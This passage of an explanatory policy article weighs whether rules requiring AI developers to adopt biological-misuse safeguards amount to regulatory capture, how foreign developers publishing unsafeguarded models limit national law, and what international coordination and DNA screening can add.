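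But any rule that removes the advantage of weak safeguards will, by design, help companies that have already paid for strong ones, so a benefit to Anthropic does not show that the rule is bad. A law would look more like regulatory capture if it required Anthropic's own methods, exempted its existing models or let established companies choose the testers. It would look less like capture if it accepted any safeguard that passed an independent test and applied only to models that could give dangerous help. Amodei's plan would also slow the leading companies, including his own. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed Amodei's September call for a slower pace, which makes it less likely that the idea serves Anthropic alone, though a group of leading companies can also use regulation to keep out newcomers.

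### Developers beyond the reach of national law

American rules would not stop a Chinese developer from publishing an equally capable model without safeguards, which an attacker in the United States could download. The rules would then help only while American models stayed ahead. A strict law could shorten that lead if it slowed American companies but not their foreign competitors.

The argument that regulation would let foreign competitors catch up is stronger against a general slowdown than against biological safeguards. Classifiers and broad filters need not delay a launch by much, so a law requiring them would give competitors very little time to catch up. While American models lead, they are also the ones that need safeguards most urgently.

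Both companies accept that national rules are not enough. Lehane writes that compatible international standards will be necessary. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls on chips. He also praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Countries can use a hotline to warn each other about a dangerous model, but it doesn't require either country to make its developers adopt safeguards.

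The European Union can pressure foreign developers that want European customers by threatening their access to its market. It has little power over a company that gives its model away and earns nothing in Europe, and it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The remaining protections against misuse of those copies are physical ones such as DNA screening, which a country can enforce on its own suppliers without any AI developer's cooperation.
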